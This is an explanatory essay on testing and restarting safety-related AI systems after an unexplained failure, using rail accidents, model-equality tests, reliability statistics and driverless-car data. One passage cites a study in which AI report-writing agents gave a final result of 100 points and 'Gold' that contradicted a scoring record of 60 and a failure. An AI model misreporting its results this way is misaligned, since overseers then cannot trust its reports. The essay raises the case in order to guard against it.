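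The wires were still there when the line reopened at 04:42 on 15 August. Two trains arrived over the affected points without trouble, because trains coming from that direction push the moving rails towards the correct position. Just after 05:40 a passenger train left in the opposite direction on a green signal, and the signaller's panel also showed the route as safe. The points were about halfway between their two positions. The driver noticed and braked, but his train hit a stationary engineering train at 13 mph. Nobody reported an injury. The project had earlier decided to secure those points in the correct position, but no one had done it.

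The final check has to cover the system in the state in which it will run. Passing a test with test equipment attached is weak evidence about the system after someone has removed the equipment, or has failed to remove all of it.

Other cases from the same series show different gaps in the checks. At Cardiff East Junction in 2016, the design omitted some redundant equipment that should have been taken out of use, and after the line reopened the signalling gave a passenger train a route that included an unsecured set of points. At Dalwhinnie in Scotland, a replacement points machine was the right type but was wired for a different setting. The planners had not noticed that the wiring needed changing, the like-for-like checks did not reveal it, and an interruption cut short the final test. A train derailed there nine months later, in 2021.

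After Waterloo, RAIB made three recommendations about the knowledge, attitudes and non-technical skills of people who design, install and test signalling. By March 2022 the rail regulator listed all three as implemented, according to *RAIB Report* (Stewart, 2022). That October, a signal at Wingfield in Derbyshire showed its red and yellow lights incorrectly after maintenance staff had disconnected and reconnected it the night before. The incident shows that a testing standard gives little protection when someone applies it wrongly. It doesn't prove that the recommendations failed, because the work at Wingfield was routine track maintenance and not a resignalling project.

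RAIB's closest case to an AI service involved software that restarted itself. On 20 October 2017, four trains ran along the Cambrian Coast line in Wales without temporary speed limits from the signalling system, which had failed to load them during an automated restart. One train approached a level crossing much too fast. A single point of failure affected both data loading and the display that staff relied on. Another project had made changes that addressed this weakness, but neither Network Rail nor the independent safety assessor knew about them. Checking the program's version number would not have revealed the fault, because the missing item was data that the program should have held in memory.

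### The warning before Fort Totten

Washington's Metrorail had a warning four years before the 2009 collision near Fort Totten. On 7 June 2005, trains were queueing in the tunnel between Foggy Bottom and Rosslyn. One stopped inside a 900-foot track circuit that failed to detect it, so the control system kept sending speed commands to the train behind. That train's operator saw the danger and stopped about 50 feet short of the train ahead. When his train later moved onto the same circuit, the circuit failed to detect it as well, and the operator of the next train stopped about 20 feet short of it.

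According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), the engineers next stopped trains from following each other through the section and began testing. They suspected an electrical fault between two cables that touched for about 3,100 feet along the tunnel wall. When they cut a tie that held the cables together, the circuit began to detect trains again. Neither cable showed any damage, and nobody ever established a definitive cause.

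The engineers had located the failure in one track circuit but could not explain it, so the root cause was unknown. They replaced every component of the circuit, a worst-case change-out of the kind Hecht describes. They also improved the test, which would have protected the rest of the network, but people did not use it.

Metrorail's technicians, like Network Rail's, test a track circuit by laying a small resistance, called a shunt, across the rails in place of a train. Metrorail's 1982 instruction specified a single shunt, ten feet inside the end where the transmitter feeds its signal into the rails. After Rosslyn showed that a circuit could detect a shunt near either end and still miss a train in the middle, Metrorail's operator issued a bulletin on 19 June 2005 that required a shunt in the middle as well. A second bulletin, in October 2006, specified shunts at both ends and in the middle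 whenever crews fitted a new make of component to the old circuits.

The engineers also wrote a program to search the stored train movements for lost trains. A four-car train cannot completely leave one circuit within three seconds of entering the next. If the first circuit clears sooner than that, it has probably stopped detecting a train that is still there. The engineers ran the program weekly for about a year, then passed it to the maintenance department and recommended monthly use. After the collision, managers said staff had been running it, but a superintendent could find no records.

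### Five days in June 2009

On the morning of 17 June 2009, a crew near Fort Totten replaced an impedance bond, a device that connects a track circuit's electronics to the rails. They had to raise the transmitter's power from 30 to 55 percent before the circuit would show as vacant. The circuit then began to flicker between vacant and occupied with no train present. The crew leader later said she had tested the circuit with three shunts and that it had detected them all. When investigators repeated the test, the circuit failed every time they placed a shunt in the middle. The NTSB concluded that the crew had not used the middle position.

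The crew waited for two trains to pass and noticed no problem, although the recorded data show that the circuit failed to detect the first one. They reported the flickering and went off duty. Maintenance technicians tested the circuit soon afterwards in the old way, with one shunt near the transmitter, and considered it safe because it passed. They did not know about the open work order for the circuit, and nobody acted on the order before the collision.

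For five days the control system failed to detect almost every train that crossed the circuit. A train that the system cannot detect receives no speed command, which its equipment treats as an order to stop. The trains had enough momentum to roll onto the next circuit, where normal commands resumed, and their operators did not consider it significant. The control centre was already receiving about 3,000 alarms a week from track circuits that appeared vacant when they should have been occupied, and about 5,000 of the opposite kind, so a few more did not stand out.

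On the afternoon of 22 June, train 214 was following another train closely and entered the circuit at only about 25 mph. It stopped entirely inside the 738-foot section. The control system then sent the train behind it a command to travel at 55 mph. That train's operator applied the emergency brake, but she had too little time to stop after train 214 came into view. She and eight other people on her train died.

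The NTSB found that the transmitter's electronics were producing stray electrical pulses, which travelled through the metal equipment racks to the receiver. There they resembled the signal that should have arrived through the rails, so the circuit showed as vacant while a train was on it. In tests of the same equipment, the pulses caused a loss of detection at a power setting of 55 percent but not at 30 or 60 percent. An engineer who restored the earlier power setting before testing, to match the old configuration, would have hidden the fault.

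Much of the equipment conformed to its specification. Investigators tested 15 safety-critical relays and found all in order. The impedance bonds met the manufacturer's requirements, and 55 percent power was within the permitted range. A technician who followed the manufacturer's maintenance procedures would not have found the pulses, but placing a shunt in the middle of the track would have exposed the danger, even to someone who knew nothing about the pulses. Testing the function that protects people can reveal a danger that checks of the parts miss, provided that the test covers the right places.

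Another circuit near Fort Totten shows that a passed test can be misleading. According to its records, crews repeatedly adjusted and verified the circuit between December 2007 and April 2009 as they replaced one bond after another, but it still failed to detect trains after each repair. The failures stopped only in August 2009, when crews replaced the electronic modules, which nobody had suspected.

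### Why the better test disappeared

The NTSB interviewed five technicians and one supervisor who had all been working for Metrorail during the Rosslyn incident, but none was familiar with the 2005 bulletin. Metrorail had left the 1982 instruction in place. The form for recording shunt tests had boxes for the two ends of a circuit but not the middle. A December 2008 draft of a new procedure had three positions, but managers had not approved it. Employees were supposed to sign for each bulletin, but Metrorail kept the signatures for only two years, so nobody could find out who had received the 2005 bulletin. The NTSB included the failure to adopt the test throughout the system in the probable cause of the collision.

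An engineer had kept the old Rosslyn parts in his office, but his analyser could not measure frequencies high enough to show the pulses. In August 2009, investigators tested the parts with suitable equipment and found pulses like those at Fort Totten. Stored data showed that the Rosslyn circuit had intermittently failed to detect trains since at least October 1988. The worst-case change-out had removed the defective parts from one tunnel but left the same design in use elsewhere. When Metrorail tested 1,482 circuits late in 2009, it found 82 with pulses in both transmitter and receiver. In eight of those circuits, the pulses were strong enough to need correction.

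A test certificate is weak evidence for someone deciding on a restart unless they also know how the test was done. The 2009 technicians could truthfully report a pass, but the decision-maker also needed to know where they had put the shunt, which version of the instruction they had followed, and whether that version included the lesson from the last unexplained failure.

### The baseline of an AI system

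An AI operator cannot repeat an acceptance test without a record of what it accepted and how it ran the test. A learned model has no complete specification, so the operator has to rely on this baseline more than it would on a signalling drawing. For the freight yard's system, a useful baseline would contain the following.

| Record | Check after the incident | What a match leaves open |
|---|---|---|
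| Hash of the weights file | Recalculate it on every server | How the server converts the weights when it loads them |
| Versions of the serving software, its libraries and the processor | Read them from the running servers, not the purchase order | Faults that appear only in heavy traffic |
| Full instructions and tool definitions | Capture the text that reaches the model | A rule that was wrong from the start |
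| Settings for choosing words and limiting length | Read them from the logged request | Ordinary random variation |
| Source, format and permitted age of connected data | Compare the register's log with the lookup times | A wrong entry by the clerk |
| Test requests with all the replies | Send the same requests again | Situations that the requests do not cover |

A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single number among the billions in the weights produces a different hash, and for practical purposes two different files never have the same one. If the hash matches that of the accepted file, the operator can stop worrying that someone has replaced or damaged the file.

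But the hash checks only the file, and the yard depends on a calculation that uses it. A server may round the weights to fewer digits to save memory, an updated library may perform part of the calculation differently, or the serving software may cut off the end of a long set of instructions. Each of these can change the replies without changing the hash. A hash taken on one server also can't show whether another server missed the last update.

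The baseline should also list what must be absent. If an engineer turned off the register lookup during a morning test and forgot to turn it back on, the weights, software versions and instructions could all still match the accepted ones, just as every wire on the Waterloo drawings could have been in its proper place. The engineers need a check like a null count to look for extra tools, test settings and temporary instructions that nobody accepted.

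Checking each item separately can also miss a contradiction between two of them. *Beyond Object Validation* (Liu, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents prepare research reports. In one case, the scoring record supported 60 points and a failed certificate, but the final report gave 100 points and a "Gold" result. Every automated check passed because each covered only one file. In another case, a report changed after the system had recorded its hash. Liu's remedy is to freeze the whole package before the final verification and to start again after any later change. The evidence is thin, since it comes from Liu's own systems and no outside organisation has replicated it, but the failure is easy to imagine in the yard. For example, the instructions might allow ten-minute-old lookups while a new version of the lookup tool assumes that every lookup is fresh, and both files would still match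 their own records.

An operator that rents its model from a supplier may have no weights file to hash. It then has only the supplier's name for the model, the supplier's assurances and the model's replies. To check for itself that the running model is the accepted one, it has to compare their behaviour.

### Why identical requests can produce different replies

Comparing behaviour is difficult because a model's replies to the same request usually vary. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each position, it calculates a probability for every possible token, and the serving software then picks one, in most services partly at random. An operator can usually turn off this randomness so that the software always picks the most probable token, but the replies may still vary. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, showed this in 2025 by sending a model the same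 prompt repeatedly.

The variation starts with rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. For example, a machine that keeps three digits might add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds 100 and 0.4 first, it rounds 100.4 to 100, then adds the other 0.4 and gets 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then rounds 100.8 to 101.

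A model performs billions of such additions. To use its processors efficiently, a server handles several customers' requests together in a batch, and the batch size can change how the additions are divided up. The same request may therefore produce slightly different probabilities when the server is busy than when it is quiet. Usually this makes no difference, because one token is much more probable than the rest. But when two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny change can reverse their order. The model bases each later token on the ones before it, so the two replies may then diverge.

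This weakens the evidence from the yard's duplicate system. The engineers sent the request to the duplicate in the evening, with no other traffic, while the original handled it on a busy afternoon. The two calculations may therefore have differed, even with the same weights and text. Such a difference is unlikely to turn a clear refusal into an instruction to use track 7, but it might change the choice between two tracks that the model rated almost equally suitable.

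Engineers can write serving software that adds the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, though this usually makes it slower. If the random seed were also fixed, the operator could compare replies character by character, and any difference would mean that something had changed. For a safety-related system, slower replies may be acceptable in return for such a sensitive test. Otherwise, the operator has to compare collections of replies.

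### Testing whether two models behave alike

*Model Equality Testing* (2024) introduced this approach for language models. The tester sends the same requests to a trusted reference copy and to the model in service. The tester then measures how far apart the two collections of replies are and works out how often chance alone would put them that far apart.

Many measures of distance would do. One common choice starts with a score for how similar any two replies are, such as the share of positions at which they have the same character. The tester then calculates three averages:

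- A, the similarity between pairs of replies from the reference
- B, the similarity between pairs of replies from the served model
- C, the similarity between pairs with one reply from each

The distance is A + B − 2C. If both systems behave alike, replies from different systems are about as similar as replies from the same system, so the three averages are nearly equal and the distance is close to zero. If the served model has changed, C usually falls and the distance grows.

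To find out how large a distance chance alone tends to produce, the tester mixes all the replies together, deals them at random into two new piles, calculates the distance again, and repeats this a thousand times. If only ten of the shuffles give a distance at least as large as the original one, chance alone would produce such a result about 1 percent of the time.

A simplified version for the yard would compare only the track chosen. Suppose that, for one request, the reference picks track 4 in 90 of 100 replies and the served model picks it in 78. About three shuffles in a hundred would produce a gap at least that wide. An operator that accepts a false-alarm rate of 5 percent would conclude that the model had changed, but one that accepts only 1 percent would not, so the operator should choose the rate before seeing the result.

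A test that never raises an alarm has no false alarms, so the operator also needs to know how often the test would miss a real change. A test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate needs about 140 replies from each model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 90 to 78 percent. For a fall one-sixth as large, from 90 to 88 percent, it needs about 3,800 replies from each model, or about 27 times as many.

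Testing takes much less work if the supplier reveals the model's probabilities. If the reference gives track 4 a probability of 0.90 and the served model gives it 0.88, a tester who can see both values may need only a few requests to be sure that the gap exceeds the usual rounding differences. An operator negotiating a contract for a safety-related use should ask for access to these probabilities.

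A test that finds no difference between the models does not prove that they are the same. If each gives track 4 in 900 of 1,000 replies, the true rates could still differ by up to about 2.6 percentage points in either direction, at 95 percent confidence. The operator therefore has to decide in advance how large a difference it can tolerate, and collect enough replies to rule out anything larger. It might tolerate a few points for a choice between two open tracks. For an instruction onto a closed track, the tolerance would be close to zero, and the test would need so many replies that the separate blocking program would be the more practical protection.

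A test can also be too sensitive, because with enough replies it will detect harmless effects of a new processor or a different batch size. The operator can allow for these by comparing the reference with itself on several machines, at busy and quiet times, before the system enters service. The baseline should therefore hold many replies to each request, collected under varied conditions, because a single approved answer would not show how much replies normally vary.

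The choice of test requests matters, as the position of the shunt does. If every request concerns a yard where the closures have not changed for hours, the served model can match the reference and the test will still not show how the system handles a closure entered four minutes earlier. An identity test will also fail, as it should, when the supplier deliberately installs a new version, and the operator then has to accept the new system on fresh evidence.

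### Serving faults that evaluations miss

In September 2025, Anthropic published a postmortem on three faults in how it served its Claude models. Its evaluations had failed to catch the faults. An evaluation is a scored set of tasks that a developer runs mainly to measure how capable a model is, and it is poorly suited to detecting a fault that affects a small share of requests.

Suppose a model normally solves 80 percent of an evaluation's 500 problems, and a serving fault ruins one request in 50. The expected score falls to 78.4 percent, but a healthy model's score typically varies by about 1.8 points in either direction because 500 problems are only a sample. The developer would have no good reason to investigate the lower score, even though a customer who sent 1,000 requests would receive about 20 ruined replies.

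The evaluation's requests may also never reach the fault. If the fault affects one server in 50 and the supplier distributes requests at random, 100 test requests will all miss that server about 13 percent of the time. If the supplier keeps each customer on the same server, the tester has a 98 percent chance of never reaching the faulty one. A customer assigned to that server would meet the fault on every request, while other customers would find the service normal.

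Pooling the replies from all the servers makes a fault harder to detect. Suppose the faulty server picks track 4 in 60 percent of its replies instead of 90 percent. The average over all 50 servers is then 89.4 percent, and the operator would need roughly 40,000 replies each from the reference and the service to have an 80 percent chance of noticing. Testing each server separately requires far fewer replies. A false-alarm rate of 5 percent per server would produce two or three false alarms among 50 healthy servers, but the operator can lower that rate to 0.1 percent and still need only about 65 replies per server, or some 3,250 in all.

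After the near miss, the yard's engineers need to know which server produced the instruction at 14:06. If the log contains its name, they can test that server with its current settings before anyone restarts it or takes it out of use. Without the name, they have to test every server, and a clean result would not rule out a faulty server, because it might have restarted by itself at six o'clock, an hour before the tests began.

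## What a record of trouble-free operation can prove

The yard's operator also has an operating history. Suppose the system sent 40,000 instructions in its first 100 days, and the operator knows of only one that was unsafe. Unlike a check against the specification, this record covers failures that the specification permits, as long as someone noticed them. It can put an upper limit on how often the system fails, although the limit is usually higher than people expect.

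### The limit after a clean record

If every instruction has the same probability p of being unsafe, and one result doesn't affect the next, the chance that n instructions are all safe is (1 − p)^n. A system that sends an average of one unsafe instruction in 10,000 has a 37 percent chance of sending 10,000 safe ones in a row, so a clean record of that length is poor evidence that the true rate is lower. The chance falls to 5 percent at about 30,000 instructions.

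Statisticians use the same formula in reverse to set an upper limit on p. They find the p that would produce a clean record 5 percent of the time and treat anything higher as implausible. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For large n this is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. An operator who always sets the limit this way will set it too low at most 5 percent of the time, which is what "95 percent confidence" means here. For 99 percent confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n.

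If the record contains one failure, the chance of a result at least this good is the chance of no failures plus the chance of exactly one, or (1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1). The factor n appears because the failure could have occurred in any of the n trials. Setting the sum equal to 0.05 gives an upper limit on p of about 4.74/n. The same method works for records with more failures.

| Unsafe instructions in the record | Limit at 95% confidence | Instructions needed to support 1 in 10,000 | Limit after 40,000 instructions |
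|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n | 30,000 | 1 in 13,400 |
| 1 | 4.74/n | 47,400 | 1 in 8,400 |
| 2 | 6.30/n | 63,000 | 1 in 6,400 |
| 3 | 7.75/n | 77,500 | 1 in 5,200 |

A clean record would have comfortably supported the yard's acceptance threshold of one unsafe instruction in 10,000, but the record including the track 7 incident does not. The system may well meet the requirement, since one failure in 40,000 is a low rate, but the operator needs another 7,400 safe instructions to show it at this level of confidence. If a search of the register's history finds two more wagons sent onto closed tracks while nobody was there, that number rises to more than 37,000.

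### Why an unexplained incident counts

A failure that nobody can explain or repeat still belongs in the operator's record, because without a known cause there is no reason to think that the conditions behind it have gone away. Excluding unexplained failures would also reward bad investigations, since the record would look cleaner when engineers found out less.

Some incidents should be left out of the record, such as those that engineers have traced to test equipment. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) discusses a case closer to the yard's, in which one program supplies data to another. An assessor may leave out the runs in which the supplying program failed, but only after identifying every such run and showing that the two programs fail independently. The assessor must also check that the bad data did not hide a failure in the program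 that received it.

In the yard, the register supplies the data. If the register's log shows that it never received the closure of track 7, the engineers could leave the incident out of the AI system's record. They would also have to leave out every other instruction based on a wrong register entry, including those that happened to be safe. The incident would still count against the yard as a whole, which the four people on the track were relying on.

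Repairing a fault does not automatically justify disregarding the failure it caused. In *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, Littlewood and Wright (1997) give no credit for a repair, even a perfect one. The little evidence available suggests that the effects of individual software faults on reliability differ by several orders of magnitude. Some faults have almost no effect, so removing one may leave the failure rate practically unchanged. An operator who has found no fault and changed nothing has a much weaker case for disregarding the failure than one who has made a repair.

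### How much more testing a failure requires

Littlewood and Wright's work began with the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The plant's owner volunteered to show that the software would fail on fewer than one in 1,000 demands, where a demand is a situation that requires a shutdown. The owner had a simulator that could produce realistic demands, and handling 4,603 of them without a failure would support the claim at 99 percent confidence. The question was what to require if the software failed partway through the test and the engineers repaired it.

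One proposal was to treat the repaired software as new and repeat the same test. This ignores the failure as well as all the successful demands before it, so an owner who kept repeating the test would eventually pass by luck, even without repairing anything.

Littlewood and Wright instead count all the demands and failures together. They use Bayesian statistics, starting from a stated belief about the failure probability (the prior) and revising it as results come in. Their prior treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely and produces almost the same numbers as the usual method. After one failure the total must reach 6,635 demands, so the later the first test failed, the shorter the second test needs to be.

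| Demand on which the first test failed | Further clean demands to show a failure probability below 1 in 1,000 (99% confidence) | Further clean demands for a 99% chance of surviving the next 46 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,634 | 9,228 |
| 1,000 | 5,635 | 8,229 |
| 2,033 | 4,602 | 7,196 |
| 4,602 | 2,033 | 4,627 |

Under the rule in the middle column, a failure late in the first test makes the second test shorter. Littlewood and Wright prefer the rule on the right, which always requires a longer test than the original 4,602. They argue that the practical question is whether the system will get through its next period of service, and that a limit on the failure probability does not settle this. Being 99 percent sure that the probability is below 1 in 1,000 leaves a 1 percent chance that it is higher, possibly much higher.

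For a long record with j failures in n runs, their prediction formula gives a chance of about (n/(n + m))^(j+1) that the next m runs will have no failure. After 40,000 instructions with none unsafe, the yard's operator would have an even chance of sending another 40,000 without an unsafe one. If one of the first 40,000 had been unsafe, that chance would be one in four, and the chance of another unsafe instruction in the next 400, about a day's work, would be roughly 2 percent.

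Littlewood and Wright assume that the true failure probability stays constant, but they acknowledge that this may be too optimistic for repaired software, because a bad repair can introduce a worse fault. If the yard restarts its system unchanged, the assumption may be more accurate than it was in their case. The reactor's regulator would still have objected, because it would not license software with a known fault, however good its statistics were.

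The yard could collect the missing 7,400 instructions without putting anyone at risk if a person approved each one before the system sent it. Every unsafe proposal would count as a failure, even if the person stopped it. This would take less than three weeks at the normal rate. It only works if the person catches every unsafe instruction.

### "Proven in use"

Functional-safety engineers have a formal version of this argument. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic and programmable safety systems, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels, from SIL 1 (least demanding) to SIL 4 (most demanding). Engineers who want to use a component that nobody has assessed under the standard can try to show that it is "proven in use".

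The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) calls the requirements "very demanding". The user needs at least:

- a formal system for collecting failure data that separates safe failures from dangerous ones, and proof that someone reviews the data regularly
- a way to judge from the data whether the component suits the intended use
- recorded hours in use and evidence that the earlier application is clearly comparable
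- records of every firmware revision, and evidence about the manufacturer's quality and configuration management.

The yard's operator could probably document the operating hours. Revision records would be harder to produce if it rents the model, because a supplier can change the software without announcing it. Whether operating history from one version can count towards the next is a separate problem. A technical specification from the standard's publisher (IEC, 2016) covers proven-in-use claims for existing software at SIL 1 and SIL 2, the two less demanding levels.

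Ladkin and Littlewood wrote their guidance partly because some developers just "put in the numbers". In their example, a client has logs of about 100 million failure-free hours for an operating system and wants to use it in a SIL 3 function. That is more than enough hours for the formula, but they count as evidence only if the inputs in the new use follow exactly the same distribution as those in the logs. Nobody is likely to be able to show this for an operating system, because its input sequences are so long and varied.

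Even a rare difference in inputs can matter. Some critical software stops performing its normal function when a particular combination of inputs switches on its maintenance mode. The client's logs would probably contain no such cases. If the new application occasionally produced that combination, the software would fail each time, although the inputs were otherwise the same. In a separate case, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on satellite navigation signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly.

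Requiring identical inputs would rule out almost every operating history, including the yard's, because next year's traffic will differ from this year's. According to Omron, a maker of industrial control equipment, the standard only requires earlier conditions to be sufficiently close to the new ones, and relies on analysis and testing where they differ. This is more practical, but someone has to decide what is close enough. The yard's engineers would need to list the known differences, such as a new siding or a busier timetable, and test each one.

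Ladkin and Littlewood also require the software to be deterministic and, in effect, to keep no memory from one run to the next. A language model that chooses words at random fails the first condition, but it can still meet the formulas' need for independent runs with a constant chance of failure. Memory is the bigger problem. If the yard system keeps earlier messages in the conversation, one misunderstanding can affect the next dozen instructions. If it reuses a wrong lookup, all the instructions sent in those ten minutes share the same error, so forty of them are closer to one trial than to forty. Starting each request in a fresh conversation with a fresh lookup would remove both links, but it would also change the system that produced the record.

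The final assumption is that people notice every failure. This assumption is often the weakest for AI systems, because a wrong answer can look normal. The yard can check old instructions against the register, but a company whose system gives legal or medical advice may have no such record. A long record can also consist mostly of easy work, with few of the situations that matter. Most of the 40,000 instructions were not sent just after someone had closed a track.

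### Why very low failure rates are out of reach

At 400 instructions a day, a limit of 1 unsafe instruction in 10,000 allows one every 25 days. Suppose the railway will tolerate only one every ten years. The rule of three applies to time as well as to runs, so the operator would need 30 years of service without an unsafe instruction to support that limit.

Butler and Finelli did a similar calculation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) for systems that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. The average time between failures would have to be about 10 billion hours. Engineers testing a single copy would wait 1.14 million years, on average, to see the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait 114 years.

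Butler and Finelli also considered whether engineers could extrapolate from the improvement they see as they remove bugs. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 98 percent after the first repair to less than 0.1 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the target. But each remaining bug is harder to find than the last, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

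Littlewood and Strigini examined the same problem in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993). Ladkin and Littlewood cite both papers when they conclude that statistical evaluation alone is rarely enough and that assessors usually also need to know about the design.

Systems that receive inputs slowly and that engineers can test quickly are an exception. Butler and Finelli dismiss this exception for flight control, which handles ten or more inputs a second, but it might help the yard. Thirty years of service is about 4.4 million instructions, and enough duplicate systems could process that many in days or weeks. A program could check each instruction against a simulated register. The hard part would be generating 4.4 million realistic requests, including the awkward timing of closures, and the test would detect only the kinds of failure that the checking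 program could recognise.

### Combining the record with earlier confidence

Engineers usually know more about a system than how many times it has failed. They have inspected the design, run acceptance tests and perhaps used similar systems before. Bayesian methods can include this knowledge in the prior, but few engineers could honestly assign a probability to every possible failure rate. They might only be able to say something like "I am 80 percent confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000".

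Conservative Bayesian inference works with such partial statements. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that infinitely many priors fit a statement like this, and that the method chooses the one that gives the lowest final confidence. The method therefore gives the engineers no benefit from prior beliefs they did not state.

Suppose the yard's engineers were 90 percent confident, before the system entered service, that the chance of an unsafe instruction was at most 1 in 100,000. They want to be 95 percent confident that it is below 1 in 10,000. With a clean record, the worst case puts the 90 percent at exactly 1 in 100,000, the least reliable value they allowed, and the other 10 percent just above 1 in 10,000, the unacceptable value that is hardest to rule out. After 8,300 clean instructions, the weights of these two possibilities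 are about 0.83 and 0.044, so the first accounts for 95 percent of the total. Without the prior, the engineers would need 30,000 clean instructions.

One failure reverses this, because the worst case now puts the 90 percent at the lowest failure probability that the engineers consider possible. A nearly perfect system is the least likely to have produced the failure. If they allowed a probability of zero, the failure would disprove it and they would lose all of their earlier confidence, so they need to state a minimum. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests basing it on something like the chance of a mechanical fault. With a minimum of 1 in a million, the yard would need about 54,000 instructions, more than the 47,400 it would need with no prior.

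So this method is much more useful before an incident than after one. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extended it to records that contain failures, because driverless cars crash and their developers cannot wait for a record without failures. But the extension does not show whether the original 90 percent was sensible. The engineers who chose that figure did not expect the track 7 incident, and they should probably lower it.

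The same approach can guide a gradual restart. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which the developer limits the early stages of deployment and uses safe operation in each stage to justify the next. The yard could begin with a few sidings where nobody works on the track, although success there would be weak evidence of safety in the busier parts.

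### What driverless mileage shows

Driverless cars have the largest operating records of any AI system whose failures can kill people directly. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 170.7 million miles with no one at the wheel by December 2025 and passed 200 million in February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

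These records show whether the cars crash less often than human drivers do. The result depends on which drivers and which crashes the comparison includes.

| Miles in the study | Comparison group | Result for Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1 million | Human crash rates from published research | 55% fewer police-reported crashes, 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury |
| 25.3 million | All human-driven vehicles, from insurance claims | 88% fewer property-damage claims, 92% fewer injury claims |
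| 25.3 million | Recent human-driven vehicles with modern driver assistance | 86% fewer property-damage claims, 90% fewer injury claims |

Limiting the insurance comparison to recent vehicles reduced Waymo's advantage by only two percentage points, so the worse brakes and missing warning systems of older cars explain little of it. A later study of 56.7 million miles divided the crashes into eleven types. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. That paper compares the mix of crash types, so it doesn't need a matching human crash rate. Its results are consistent with these findings, but they cannot show how often the cars crash.

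Comparisons with human drivers call for caution. Waymo's own researchers carried out the 7.1-million-mile study, and they had to estimate how many minor crashes human drivers didn't report. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divides incidents from a public database by autonomous miles driven in California and gets 1.67 per million miles, against about 2.1 police-reported crashes for human drivers. The two rates count different things. The database includes near misses and software anomalies that no human driver would report to the police. It also includes incidents from outside California, while the mileage covers only that state and only four of the years in the database. The paper itself warns against relying on the comparison.

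Death rates are much harder to measure than crash rates. American drivers are involved in roughly one death per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three, even a fleet with no deaths would have to drive about 300 million miles to support a claim of doing better. Waymo's software has also changed many times as its cars have accumulated miles, and they have driven in only a few metropolitan areas.

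A low average crash rate may justify keeping a fleet on the road, but it is much weaker evidence about the fault behind a particular unexplained crash, because that fault could cause crashes too rarely to change the average much. The yard's operator could similarly compare the AI system's record with that of its human dispatchers, if it has records of the dispatchers' mistakes and counts near misses the same way for both.

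### Estimating the failures nobody has seen

A failure count covers only the kinds of failure that people have already seen. Airbus jets had flown millions of hours before an unsuspected flaw made Qantas flight 72 pitch down violently in 2008. Statisticians use the Good–Turing estimate to judge how much remains unseen. If a naturalist catches 1,000 animals and 40 of them belong to species caught only once, the chance that the next animal belongs to a new species is about 40 in 1,000. The estimate works because catching many species only once suggests that the naturalist narrowly missed many others.

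*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to AI failures. It aims to let a developer stop testing once the chance of a new kind of failure is low enough. An ordinary 95 percent limit doesn't work for this, because a developer who checks it every day and stops on the first good result will stop too early more than 5 percent of the time.

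One solution is to treat the test as a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with one dollar and bets that the chance of a new kind of failure in each session is below, say, 10 percent. In the simplest version, each session without a new kind of failure multiplies the money by 1.1, and each session with one multiplies it by 0.1. If the true chance is 10 percent or more, the game does not favour the gambler, who then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. The developer can therefore stop at 20 dollars and conclude with 95 percent confidence that the chance is below 10 percent, however often anyone has checked the results. This would take 32 sessions in a row without a new kind of failure, compared with 29 for a test of fixed length. The full method averages over many bet sizes and starting times, because early testing usually reveals many new failures and would bankrupt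 a gambler who started at once.

Li and colleagues analyzed about 5,000 recorded sessions of people using AI coding agents. A language model identified the failures, and the researchers grouped them into 538 types. They then drew sessions at random to simulate testing, and needed 3,045 on average to establish that the chance of a new type of failure was below 10 percent. The same number of sessions without any failure would support an upper limit of about 1 in 1,000 on the chance of failure. Coding agents fail in so many ways that even long tests leave many of them undiscovered.

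The guarantee depends on drawing the test sessions from the same mix of tasks that the system will handle in use, or from a mix that differs in a known way. The method counts every failure equally, whether it is a misspelled comment or a deleted database. Li and colleagues acknowledge that no amount of sampling can put an upper limit on the expected harm if a very rare failure could do unlimited damage.

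The developer also has to decide when two failures are of the same kind. One practical definition that Li and colleagues suggest is that a failure is new if the existing remedies would not have prevented it. The yard's engineers cannot apply this definition yet, because they have not confirmed what caused the incident and may have no remedy. If the system next sends wagons onto track 3, they will not know whether the cause is the old fault or a new one.

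## Re-testing and attempts to reproduce the fault

The yard's engineers would learn more from seeing the system choose track 7 once more, in a safe test, than from another month of safe instructions. They could change one condition at a time until the failure stopped, then check that a repair prevents it. A re-test that reproduces the failure can therefore confirm a cause. A re-test that passes is much weaker evidence, because it shows only that the failure did not occur on that occasion under those conditions. When people are in a hurry to restart, their engineers can easily report that the system passed when they were only unable to reproduce the fault.

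### How much a pass is worth

Suppose a fault appears at random in one run out of 10,000. The chance that the faulty system passes 500 re-tests in a row is 0.9999^500, or about 95 percent, so 500 clean re-tests, like 500 clean runs in operation, are weak evidence that the fault is absent.

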